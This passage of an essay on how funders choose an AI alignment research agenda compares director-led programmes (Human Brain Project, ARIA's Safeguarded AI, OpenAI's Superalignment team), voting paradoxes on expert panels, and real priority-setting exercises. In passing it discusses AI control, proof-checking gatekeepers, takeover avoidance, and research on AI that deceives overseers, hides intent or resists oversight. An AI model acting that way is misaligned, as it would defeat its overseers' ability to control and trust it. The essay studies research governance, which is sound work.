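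Giving the choice to one director has advantages. Some plans work only as a whole, and a committee that funds the two parts it likes and drops the third may get nothing for its money. One person can also change course quickly. Perhaps the best argument is that an unpopular theory gets a proper test. The journalist Stefan Theil notes in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* that peer review tends to favour established ideas. An approach that most of a field thinks hopeless will therefore usually get grants too small to show whether it works.

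But the director may have picked the wrong conception of alignment, and the people most likely to notice are those who were not hired. Outsiders may also mistake agreement within the programme for agreement in the field. If candidates compete for the job, the funder may prefer whoever promises most. Groves faced little of this at the Manhattan Project because others had settled his goal before he arrived. A European brain project, a British AI programme and a team at OpenAI are closer comparisons for a director of alignment research.

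### The Human Brain Project

Henry Markram became known in 1994 for recording from two living neurons at once. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The project used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small column of a rat's cortex. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a simulation of the whole human brain, with its 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, was possible within ten years. He expected it to help explain brain diseases and speed up the search for drugs, and perhaps to be conscious.

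Many neuroscientists doubted that this was possible, and some doubted that it was worth doing. They said that copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would reveal little about its software, and that a detailed copy of the brain might reveal just as little about memory or emotion. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, added that nobody had a detailed map of the brain's connections to guide such a simulation, or any precise hypotheses for it to test. Markram's critics therefore disagreed with his method, and they would not have accepted even a working simulation as evidence that anyone understood the brain.

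The European Commission chose a side by funding Markram. It had created a competition for "flagship" projects worth about €1 billion each, largely to help European industry catch up in computing. In January 2013, a secret jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, picked the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene. Christoph Ebell, who later became the brain project's executive director, told Theil that Markram had told the politicians "exactly what they wanted to hear". Ebell also said the promises grew when someone in a meeting asked for a more exciting version, and soon everyone was repeating it, including the scientists.

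The Human Brain Project's proposal of October 2010 described a vaguer goal than the talk did. Its main goal was to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain, alongside new supercomputers, treatments for brain disease and intelligent robots. Its "litmus test" was to compare the properties of the models with data from experiments. That test works well for a single neuron, whose firing researchers can record, but less well for a whole brain, because scientists who disagree about what matters in a brain will also disagree about which properties a model has to reproduce.

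Many sceptics joined anyway. Frégnac and Laurent say that they and others trusted that the details would be worked out collectively. But the Commission had given one institution and three principal investigators nearly all the power to design and manage the project. Mediators later found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board of directors, and therefore how money was distributed among 112 institutions. They also found that board members' own projects benefited. Markram also sat on every advisory board that he reported to.

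In spring 2014 the three-man executive board planned the project's second phase and cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as decision-making. It also dropped research on monkeys and other primates. The 18 principal investigators in the cognitive programme resigned, including their leader, Stanislas Dehaene. The cuts made sense if the goal was a simulation built up from cells, because experiments on decision-making were peripheral to that. But many of the scientists had joined to find out how the brain works, and they saw the board as abandoning that goal.

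On 7 July 2014 they and their allies published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. The signatories wrote that the project's approach was too narrow and likely to miss its goals, and they asked for a transparent review of its science and management. If the Commission did not agree to this, they wanted it to give the money to individual researchers through ordinary grants. The message had 154 signatures at first and eventually more than 800.

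The signatories also put pressure on the project by pledging not to apply for grants for "partnering projects". The Commission was paying only about half of the planned €100 million a year, and the rest depended on outside scientists winning these grants from their own governments. Frégnac and Laurent warned that the boycott could leave the project's databases empty.

In Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, Markram said that the critics were a minority and that complaints about transparency were "entirely groundless". The physicist who led the computing section said his people were happy. The Commission also stood by the project at first. According to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014), officials defended the project's ability to set its own research scope but agreed to examine its management.

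In September the project's board of directors set up a mediation (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, 2024). The 27 mediators came from inside and outside the project, and in March 2015 all but two sided with the critics on almost every point. They called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain and about the benefits to health (quoted in World Economic Forum, *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project*, 2015). They fully supported its work on databases and software. They recommended fewer activities, objectives achievable in the time available, open competitions for part of the money and the return of cognitive neuroscience.

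The directors had already voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported. A 22-member governing board replaced it. Ebell said every group, including Markram's, would now have to reapply for funding every two years.

When the project ended in September 2023, it had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a Nature feature reprinted in Scientific American. It had not simulated a human brain, but its researchers had published more than 3,000 papers and mapped about 200 brain regions in a three-dimensional atlas. They had also built personalised computer models of patients' brains, which doctors were testing in a trial of epilepsy surgery with 356 patients at 11 French hospitals.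 Their data and software are available through EBRAINS, an online platform for which the Commission granted another €38 million in 2024.

Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts writing for the Commission, describe the project's specific objective as building a digital infrastructure for neuroscience, and they judge the results impressive by that standard. The original grant application did include that objective, but it also aimed "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it, although those counts do not measure progress in understanding the brain.

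Removing the director also had a drawback, because Markram's plan had at least given the project a central goal, though probably the wrong one. Frégnac, who had complained in 2014 that three people held too much power, complained in 2023 that the project's output was "fragmented and mosaic-like". David Hansel, who had signed the open letter, said that the project never had a list of reasonable top questions.

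The project also didn't properly test Markram's theory. The mediators were probably right that he could not simulate a human brain in ten years, but he led the work for less than two, so his defenders can still say that nobody tried it properly. The graphene project, chosen by the same jury, caused little controversy. Critics of the brain project mostly attribute this to governance, since all the leaders of the graphene sub-projects sat on the executive board. Theil adds that the graphene project had a strict engineering mission, to find commercial uses for a known material. The mission may have mattered more, because board members can share power much more easily when they want the same thing.

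### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds high-risk research and gives its programme directors unusual freedom. One director, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), received £59 million for a plan he described in his programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). He acknowledged that most people considered the standard of safety he wanted impossible or impracticable.

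No finite set of tests can cover everything an AI might meet, so Dalrymple wanted a proof that covers every plausible situation, even if there are infinitely many. Before anyone may deploy the system, the developer must prove that from every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most some small number.

Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the part of the world where the AI will act, because an electricity grid can fail even when the software runs as written. It also needs a precise definition of harm. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

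People could not write all this by hand, so Dalrymple proposed using AI for most of the work. Some AIs would help experts describe the world and specify what counts as safe, and people would audit the result. Others would search for a proof, which a small, trusted program would check. Developers would train the AI that ran the grid so that it was easy to prove things about its behaviour. Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper". Nobody would have to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a false proof would fail the check, but people would still have to trust the model of the world.

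He divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection to the plan. The first would build modelling tools, to answer people who said that nobody could specify safety in the real world. The second would train AI to use those tools, to answer the objection that provably safe systems could never compete economically. It would succeed if it produced a controller that outperformed uncertified rivals in a simulation of some important system. The third would put a system into use, because sceptics said that nobody would buy one. This is a good approach for a director in a minority, since he told his critics in advance which results should change their minds.

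Dalrymple's largest ambition was to use proofs about power grids and supply chains to reach a political agreement that would achieve Takeover Avoidance. If the world's AI developers were persuaded that the gatekeeper worked, they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems until people had defences against rogue AI. Using a simple game-theoretic model, he argued that the agreement could hold if the wait was under about 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Under those conditions, no developer would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it.

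ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation, possibly a new one, for the second technical area. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* asked for strong security, secrecy about most of the research, and a board whose key mission was to keep decisions about the technology in the service of humanity. It also asked for governance that would keep the organisation aligned with the programme's mission. Dalrymple and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director, would support the winner. ARIA offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals.

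ARIA never made the award. In its interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon produce many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants.

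He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that he could stop it so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and they called the chief executive, who said, "Great, let's do it." All four people in these conversations were at ARIA.

The third technical area changed next. ARIA had funded a first phase of projects on physical systems, including one in which researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It let those projects finish but cancelled the planned second phase and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress, which it says had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The programme was supposed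 to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a much safer channel than a general-purpose chatbot, but such a channel does much less to reduce the danger if anyone can get the same AI without it.

Dalrymple then decided to become a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In May 2026 she published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. It starts from a different problem: AI agents write software much faster than anyone can verify it. The £18 million has gone into a larger set of open-source tools that let many AI agents produce software and designs, along with proofs that the results are correct. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where attackers are also using AI. An American military programme had already shown that verified components could withstand sustained attacks. Researchers are to move on to hardware and physical systems as the tools improve.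 The programme ends in late 2027.

The cybersecurity work has since become a rolling competition. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams build critical software in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break it. ARIA has also moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

### Whether ARIA's goal moved

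ARIA presents all this as a change of method. Dalrymple's interview opens with the statement that conviction in the vision "remains unchanged", and when Ammann took over, the agency said the core mission was still to build mathematical tools for assurance.

The people in charge kept the mathematical tools, which were the method, but replaced much of the goal. In 2024 the tools were meant to show that people could safely use even a very powerful AI if a gatekeeper controlled what it did, and so make an international agreement possible. Ammann says that timely agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

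The programme changed its answers to both questions that define a conception of alignment. Dalrymple mainly wanted guarantees about an AI agent and its effects on the world. Ammann mostly wants guarantees that things AI produces, such as code, match a specification. This is closer to Task Reliability, although verified software should also make it harder for a rogue AI, or a criminal with an ordinary one, to break into important systems. The programme now even partly assumes alignment. The benefit from AI agents depends on how reliable and aligned they are, so Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

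Dalrymple's thesis already mentioned resilience against rogue AI, and Ammann's still includes AI controllers for physical systems among its later applications. A British taxpayer who wanted fewer disasters caused by AI might reasonably approve of both programmes. But someone who supported the first because it might lead to a treaty no longer has that reason to support the work.

The changes may well have been right. It would have been a waste to spend £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to develop anyway, and worse to do so out of pride in the original plan. But neither faster progress in AI nor the spread of powerful models shows whether a gatekeeper would work. The first means only that ARIA need not pay for certain abilities, and the second that a gatekeeper would be harder to impose.

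### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, directed by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an experienced alignment researcher there. In episode 24 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2023), Leike said the team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027.

The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* reports that the team defined its task as ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The worry came from Takeover Avoidance, but the standard resembled Task Reliability and didn't specify whose intent the systems should follow. The directors also chose the method, which was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable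 systems step by step. This method is difficult because somebody has to check the automated researcher's work before anyone has solved the problem it is working on.

OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. This was a large commitment, though its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI never kept the promise. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team within days, less than a year after announcing it. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Longterm Wiki).

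OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. It replaced a single programme that had its own deadline and reserved budget with alignment research spread across the company. This research has to compete with other work for computing power. It did continue, and in 2025, a year after the team ended, OpenAI warned about training models to hide their intent. But the directors' four-year plan ended with the team. Their deadline is still some months away, and nobody can know whether they would have met it.

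### Who could overrule the director

Formally, Markram answered to the European Commission. The official in charge of the flagships said in 2014 that the Commission monitored them closely and could intervene. Yet it did little about the project's governance until the scientists revolted, and Theil doubts that the changes would have happened without the revolt. In practice, Markram was overruled by people whose labour and grant applications he needed. An alignment director who controlled all the money and employed all the staff would face no such check.

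Dalrymple's superiors could have stopped him, but they encouraged him to go faster. ARIA's system worked well for deciding whether to spend £18 million on a plan its author no longer believed in, but it was less suited to deciding whether the programme should still aim at a gatekeeper agreement. No one outside ARIA had to consent to changing that aim, including the teams that had spent months on proposals.

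Sutskever and Leike had less power than either. They could define superalignment however they liked, but other people at OpenAI decided how much computing power they got. They did not get the share they were promised, even though Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. Management could in effect overrule them without disputing their research plan, by not supplying the computing power it needed.

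The three programmes also changed course on different grounds. The mediators of the Human Brain Project relied on expert judgement about what was feasible, because no experiment had shown that Markram's simulation would fail. Dalrymple had measurements of AI progress, which are better evidence, but they were more about the world around his programme than about his theory. OpenAI's team seems to have ended over resources and priorities, without any research result for or against its plan.

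Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun because of a measurement that the gun's supporters accepted. None of these three programmes produced a result like that. Dalrymple came closest, because he had written down the objections he meant to refute. A certified controller that beat its uncertified rivals would have answered the economic objection, and repeated failure to build one would have supported the objection. However, ARIA cancelled the technical area that was supposed to try to build such a controller.

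## Giving the choice to a panel of experts

A funder that does not want a handful of insiders to decide, as they did at ARIA, could invite a few dozen experts with different conceptions of alignment, ask each to rank the possible research agendas, and combine the rankings into one. No single opinion would determine the choice, and one expert's mistakes might cancel out another's.

Mistakes tend to cancel when experts are all estimating the same thing. If Groves had asked twenty physicists separately how much plutonium a bomb needed, the average might have been better than most of the answers. There is much less reason to trust the average when experts want different things, because they are not all estimating one correct answer.

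### Three camps and three agendas

Suppose a panel has three camps of equal size, each holding one of the three conceptions of alignment, and can fund one of three agendas. Agenda A is about detecting hidden goals in AI systems, B is about making systems perform tasks reliably, and C is about the social effects of systems in use.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
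| Takeover Avoidance | A | B | C |
| Task Reliability | B | C | A |
| Social Judiciousness | C | A | B |

The example is invented, but the second choices are plausible. The reliability camp might prefer C to A because C at least concerns products that people already use. The social camp might prefer A to B because tools for inspecting AI give outsiders some power over the companies, while reliability mostly helps the companies sell more.

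Suppose the panel votes on the agendas two at a time. A beats B with the votes of the takeover and social camps, B beats C with the votes of the takeover and reliability camps, and C beats A with the votes of the reliability and social camps. The panel therefore has no consistent ranking, even though every member has one. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in the eighteenth century.

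Committees often don't notice the problem because they vote on two options at a time and eliminate the loser. If the chair puts A against B first, A wins and then loses to C, so the panel funds C. If the chair puts B against C first, B wins and then loses to A, so the panel funds A. If the chair starts with C against A, the panel funds B. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result, and the minutes will show a two-thirds majority for the winner in the final vote.

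Members who foresee this have a reason to vote insincerely. If the panel votes on A against B first and everyone votes sincerely, the takeover camp ends up with C, its last choice. If the camp votes for B in that round instead of A, its favourite, B wins and then beats C, so the camp gets its second choice. Anyone reading the voting record later would think the camp cared most about reliable performance.

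A cycle is not inevitable. Someone who fears takeover might well put B last, since a more accurate model may also be better at deceiving its overseers. If that camp ranks the agendas A, C, B and the other camps keep their rankings, C beats both A and B, so it wins whatever order the votes are held in. It is hard to say how often real alignment researchers would produce a cycle, because none of the panels described below asked its members to rank whole agendas.

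### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to what any such rule can do. He considered procedures that take a ranking from each member and return a ranking for the group, and he asked for five things:

- The result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- The procedure works whatever coherent rankings the members have.
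- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
- The group's preference between two options depends only on how members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions except "in the very simplest of cases" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). A majority vote works when there are only two options, but the problem arises with three or more.

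The last condition means that a panel choosing between hidden goals and reliable performance should not change its mind because members have changed their views about social effects. Without it, someone could change the choice between two agendas by adding a third that nobody intends to fund.

Panels can still make decisions, but each has to give up at least one of the conditions. Pairwise majority voting gives up the first because it can produce a cycle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as a failure to produce an ordering. Appointing a director gives up the fourth.

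### Majorities that contradict themselves

Funders also want reasons from their experts, and these are harder to combine than one might expect. Suppose the panel will fund agenda A only if two statements are true: that AI systems will probably develop hidden goals within a few years, and that researchers could learn to detect such goals in time.

One third of the members accept both statements. Another third think that hidden goals are likely but that detecting them is hopeless. The rest think that detection is feasible but that hidden goals are unlikely. Two-thirds of the panel therefore accept the first statement, two-thirds accept the second, and two-thirds deny that both are true. If the panel reported its majority views, it would affirm both statements and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

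The panel will recommend funding A if the chair asks for a vote on the reasons, but the same people with the same beliefs will recommend the opposite if the chair asks only for a vote on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved more generally that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of views from the members, gives every member equal weight, and settles each statement using only the members' views on that statement.

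This problem is in one way worse for a funder than Arrow's theorem, because choosing panel members who share a goal would not avoid it. The members in this example could all fear takeover and disagree only about the evidence.

### Three ways around the problem

Members could score the agendas instead of ranking them. Arrow's procedures use only the order of each member's preferences, while scores can also show how strong those preferences are. Suppose each camp gives its favourite 10 points and its last choice 0. The takeover camp gives B a 6, the reliability camp gives C a 4, and the social camp gives A a 3. The totals are 13 for A, 16 for B and 14 for C, so B wins and the order of voting no longer matters.

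This works only if a 6 from one camp means the same as a 6 from another. Someone who expects human extinction may think that A matters a thousand times more than anything else, but the scale stops at 10. Camps can also exaggerate. The social camp prefers A to B, so it could raise its score for A from 3 to 10, and A would win with 20 points. Members asked to score "importance" will also want to know what the work is supposed to be important for. If the organiser tells them, the organiser has chosen the conception of alignment. Otherwise, each member will use a different one, and the totals will not mean much.

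Bargaining looks more promising, because a panel can divide a budget without deciding which conception is right. Each camp could take a third of the money and fund its own agenda. But somebody has to set the shares, and if a majority can do it, two of the camps can always gain by changing the division. Suppose the takeover and reliability camps take half each and leave the social camp with nothing. The social camp can then offer the reliability camp 60 per cent and keep 40, which makes both better off. The takeover camp can make the next offer, and so on.

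The funder could stop this by giving each camp a veto, but then the camp with the richest outside donors can hold out longest. Or it could fix equal shares in advance, but then it must decide how many camps there are, and the takeover camp would have a good reason to present itself as two. Splitting the money also works poorly if one agenda undoes another's work, as some takeover researchers think reliability research does.

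Deliberation might help even if nobody gives up a favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings behind Condorcet's paradox do not fit on such a line. The middle of three options on a line can never be anybody's last choice, but each agenda in the example is some camp's last choice.

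Suppose that after a week of discussion the panel agrees that the agendas differ mainly in how far ahead they look, with C at the near end, B in the middle and A at the far end. The social camp, whose favourite is C, would now put B second. B then beats both of its rivals, and the chair can no longer choose the winner. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved a similar result for judgments, showing that the contradictions disappear if the members can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other.

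So experts do not need to agree on which agenda is best if they can agree on how the agendas differ. Even that is hard for people who hold different conceptions of alignment. The result also depends on which difference they use to order the agendas. If the panel had instead ordered them by how much they trouble AI companies, with A between B and C, the reliability camp would have put A second and A would have won. A persuasive member could therefore influence the result by framing the discussion, as the chair did by ordering the votes.

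### Who counts as an expert

All these procedures require someone to choose the panel's members. If the takeover camp has five of the nine seats, A wins every vote and the theorems hardly matter.

An organiser can bias a panel without meaning to. Inviting people who wrote well-known papers on "alignment" would bring in many who fear takeover, because they used the term first. Inviting people from machine learning conferences would bring in more who think of alignment as reliability. The organiser might have to look in law or sociology departments to find people who study how AI affects policing or mental health. Asking the first members to suggest others would not correct the bias, since safety and ethics researchers mostly cite their own side.

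Someone who has spent ten years looking for hidden goals in neural networks is well placed to judge whether a new method finds them, but has no special authority on how to weigh a small chance of takeover against an injustice that is already happening. It would be reasonable to let experts judge which research is feasible and let another body, with a better claim to speak for the public, judge what the research is for. The panels that funders and governments have used mostly ask the same people to do both.

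### A survey of 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has made the most explicit attempt to turn expert opinion into a ranked list. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

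Respondents picked the fields they knew and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

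Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest (21.25), followed by tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and scheming (20.19), and monitoring of AI agents (19.70). Six of the top ten areas were about better evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Mathematical theories of how neural networks learn came at the bottom. Of the 53 experts, 52 thought at least one area was both important and tractable.

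The ranking rests on few ratings. The winning area's perfect 5 for importance came from three people. Sixteen people rated the search for hidden abilities in models, which came sixth, so that result is much more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the scores as rough indications.

They also left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The researchers had spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories, and in February they wrote to 45 more people in the neglected ones, but most answers still came from other categories. Of the 43 respondents who described their backgrounds, 84 per cent worked in machine learning or computer science. A funder who used the list would find no fairness research on it and might easily assume it had scored low, when hardly anybody had rated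 it.

The definition of importance also favours some conceptions over others. A takeover or an engineered pandemic would easily pass the threshold of 100 deaths, but a hiring system that treats thousands of people unfairly probably would not, however many experts thought it mattered. One social question, managing conflicts between different values, still ranked tenth, but only four people rated it.

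The $10 million budget in the tractability question also had a large effect. Respondents gave the protection of models against unauthorised access 4.75 for importance, the joint third-highest score, but it came 44th overall because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with a billion dollars to spend should not fund areas in the order they are ranked. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this and list such areas separately as long-term opportunities.

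Average ratings can also hide disagreement among experts. Twelve people rated the design of AI systems whose safety others can verify. The survey's organisers cite work by Dalrymple, ARIA's former programme director, as an example of this area. It ranked 45th, with a fairly high average importance rating of 3.92, but experts disagreed about it more than about any other area. Its importance ratings varied so much that at least one person must have given it the lowest possible score and at least one the highest, and probably nobody's considered view was that it was "fairly important". A director could have found experts to support either funding this work heavily or not funding it at all.

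Because respondents rated only the fields they knew, few can have compared, say, monitoring agents with protecting data centres. The ranking therefore compares different groups' enthusiasm for their own subjects. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check how far people favoured their own work. The ranking is useful for finding where specialists think modest grants would help, but it is weak evidence about which field should come first.

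### The Singapore Consensus

A much larger group of more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Chinese and Western universities, and several governments' AI safety institutes. A planning committee of eight drafted a survey of the field before the meeting and revised it several times in response to comments. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

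Despite its title, the paper by Song and colleagues is a list. It describes open problems under three headings: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It doesn't specify which should come first or how much money each should get. O'Brien and colleagues looked for a ranking in this and several other overviews and found that none of them contained an attempt at one.

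That helps explain how so many people could agree, even though their field was divided on basic facts. Song and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that 33 governments supported, which found that some experts consider loss of control to AI within several years implausible while others consider it likely. Two people on opposite sides of that question can both accept a document that includes research on loss of control, but they would probably not both accept one that put it first.

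The organisers acknowledge that some definitions of alignment in use are incompatible, and that researchers know too little about what "goals" or "values" AI systems have, if any. Much of the work therefore uses a less demanding definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", which is close to Task Reliability and does not specify whose intentions count. The organisers call disagreement over how AI should behave a "fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest managing it with methods from voting and social choice theory. Their advice concerns choosing an AI system's values, but it would also apply to choosing a research programme.

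A second meeting, in May 2026, went a little further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth heading for societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also called three priorities critical: dealing with misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and learning to evaluate and control AI that resists oversight. It listed the research that experts considered most urgent in each of seven policy areas, from cyber attacks to child safety and mental health.

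This is more useful to a funder than the 2025 version, and it covers more of what Social Judiciousness is about. But a director still could not use it to choose between two good proposals, because Bengio and colleagues do not rank the seven areas or the three critical priorities, and the priorities are broad enough to cover most of the field. Agreement that all these things matter is worth having, particularly between American and Chinese researchers, but it does not settle what to leave until later, which is the hard part of setting an agenda.

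### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had money to distribute, so it had to do more than make a list. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals. The first, which the institute calls control, is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that pose "risks to our collective security", even if the systems attempt them. The second, which it calls alignment, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

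It then breaks the goals into questions for eleven fields, including cryptography, economics, learning theory, cognitive science and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Complexity theorists, for instance, should look for formal guarantees that a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI, or proofs that it cannot. Economists should look for incentives that would lead strategic AI agents to behave well. This is a sensible way to recruit people who have never thought about alignment, since each can start with a familiar problem.

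The fields are ordered roughly from theoretical to empirical, not by importance. But UK AISI admits that it covers some in more detail because its own teams and their collaborators have worked on them. It also admits that many of the questions concern "debate", a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human can judge the answer. Debate came 32nd in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. The institute may still be right to focus on it, because it deliberately chose areas it thought others underrated, but a different set of experts would have written a different agenda.

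Applicants first sent in a short proposal. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team had to look able to deliver it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that a proposal had to pass all five criteria. The research sponsors who judged the proposals then spent about a month helping shortlisted applicants improve them. According to the same document, the sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications, so that they could not favour projects they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions.

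UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 a project. The figures also show that the sponsors had more power over the selection than the independent panel. The sponsors rejected around seven of every eight applications when they checked for relevance to the institute's goals, before the panel saw any. The panel then approved more than half of the rest.

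The winners vary a good deal. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI that checks hypotheses and has as little agency as possible. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is working out rules and incentives for AI systems, including what they should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training more predictable. These three would be hard to rank on a common scale, and the institute did not need to do so. It only had to decide whether each was good enough and then, unless it drew lots, which of the good ones to fund.

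### Which conceptions the fund admits

Takeover Avoidance fits the fund's two goals almost perfectly, since both goals concern systems that might attempt something dangerous. The first goal covers confining badly motivated AI, which Christiano's definition of intent alignment leaves out, and the second is close to intent alignment itself.

Looser wording on the fund's home page covers Task Reliability. There, UK AISI describes alignment as developing AI that operates "according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". By that definition, a model that makes mistakes is misaligned, although it may not threaten collective security. Researchers proposing a reliability project would probably have to show that the errors they wanted to prevent could do serious damage.

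Social Judiciousness fits the fund's definition least well. Applicants could propose non-technical work or study sycophancy, but work on data privacy was eligible only if they linked it to safety and security risks. Someone who wanted to study whether chatbots polarise their users could perhaps argue that polarisation endangers collective security. Someone studying an abusive police force's use of accurate facial recognition would struggle to make a similar case, because the system does just what its owners intend. The definition uses the word "our" without addressing that difficulty. Bergemann and Morris's project shows that the fund can support research on institutions, so its practice may be broader than its wording, but researchers deciding whether to apply can rely only on the wording.

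UK AISI lists seven advisers who are to guide the fund's direction. Four are professors of computer science or machine learning, and none holds a post in law, sociology or politics. Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise the fund specifically for seeking provable guarantees, a cause related to the one that most divided O'Brien and colleagues' respondents. Three of the seven, Bengio, Buck Shlegeris and Zico Kolter, also attended the 2025 Singapore meeting. Bengio was on that meeting's planning committee, was scientific director of ARIA's programme, and founded one of the organisations that won a grant. The institute says it considered conflicts of interest from the first stage, and there is no sign that anyone behaved improperly. But several panels that recommend similar things may be repeating the views of the same few people.

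The companies that build the most capable AI are also paying for some of the research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start. In February 2026, on the day the institute announced the grants, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* named OpenAI and Microsoft as new backers and put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams should test different assumptions.

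OpenAI joined publicly seven months after UK AISI had published its research agenda, so its money probably had little effect on the questions in it. Donors do have some influence over which applications are funded, because the institute lets each funder score them by its own criteria. A company could in good faith support work that would help its own products, and no donor has to pay for research that might embarrass it. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of this happened, because the institute has not published the funders' scores.

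In February 2026 the institute promised a second funding round for that summer. It later withdrew the promise, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. The reviewers had chosen carefully among hundreds of proposals, but they had no control over whether there would be more money to allocate.

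## When to concentrate research and when to spread it

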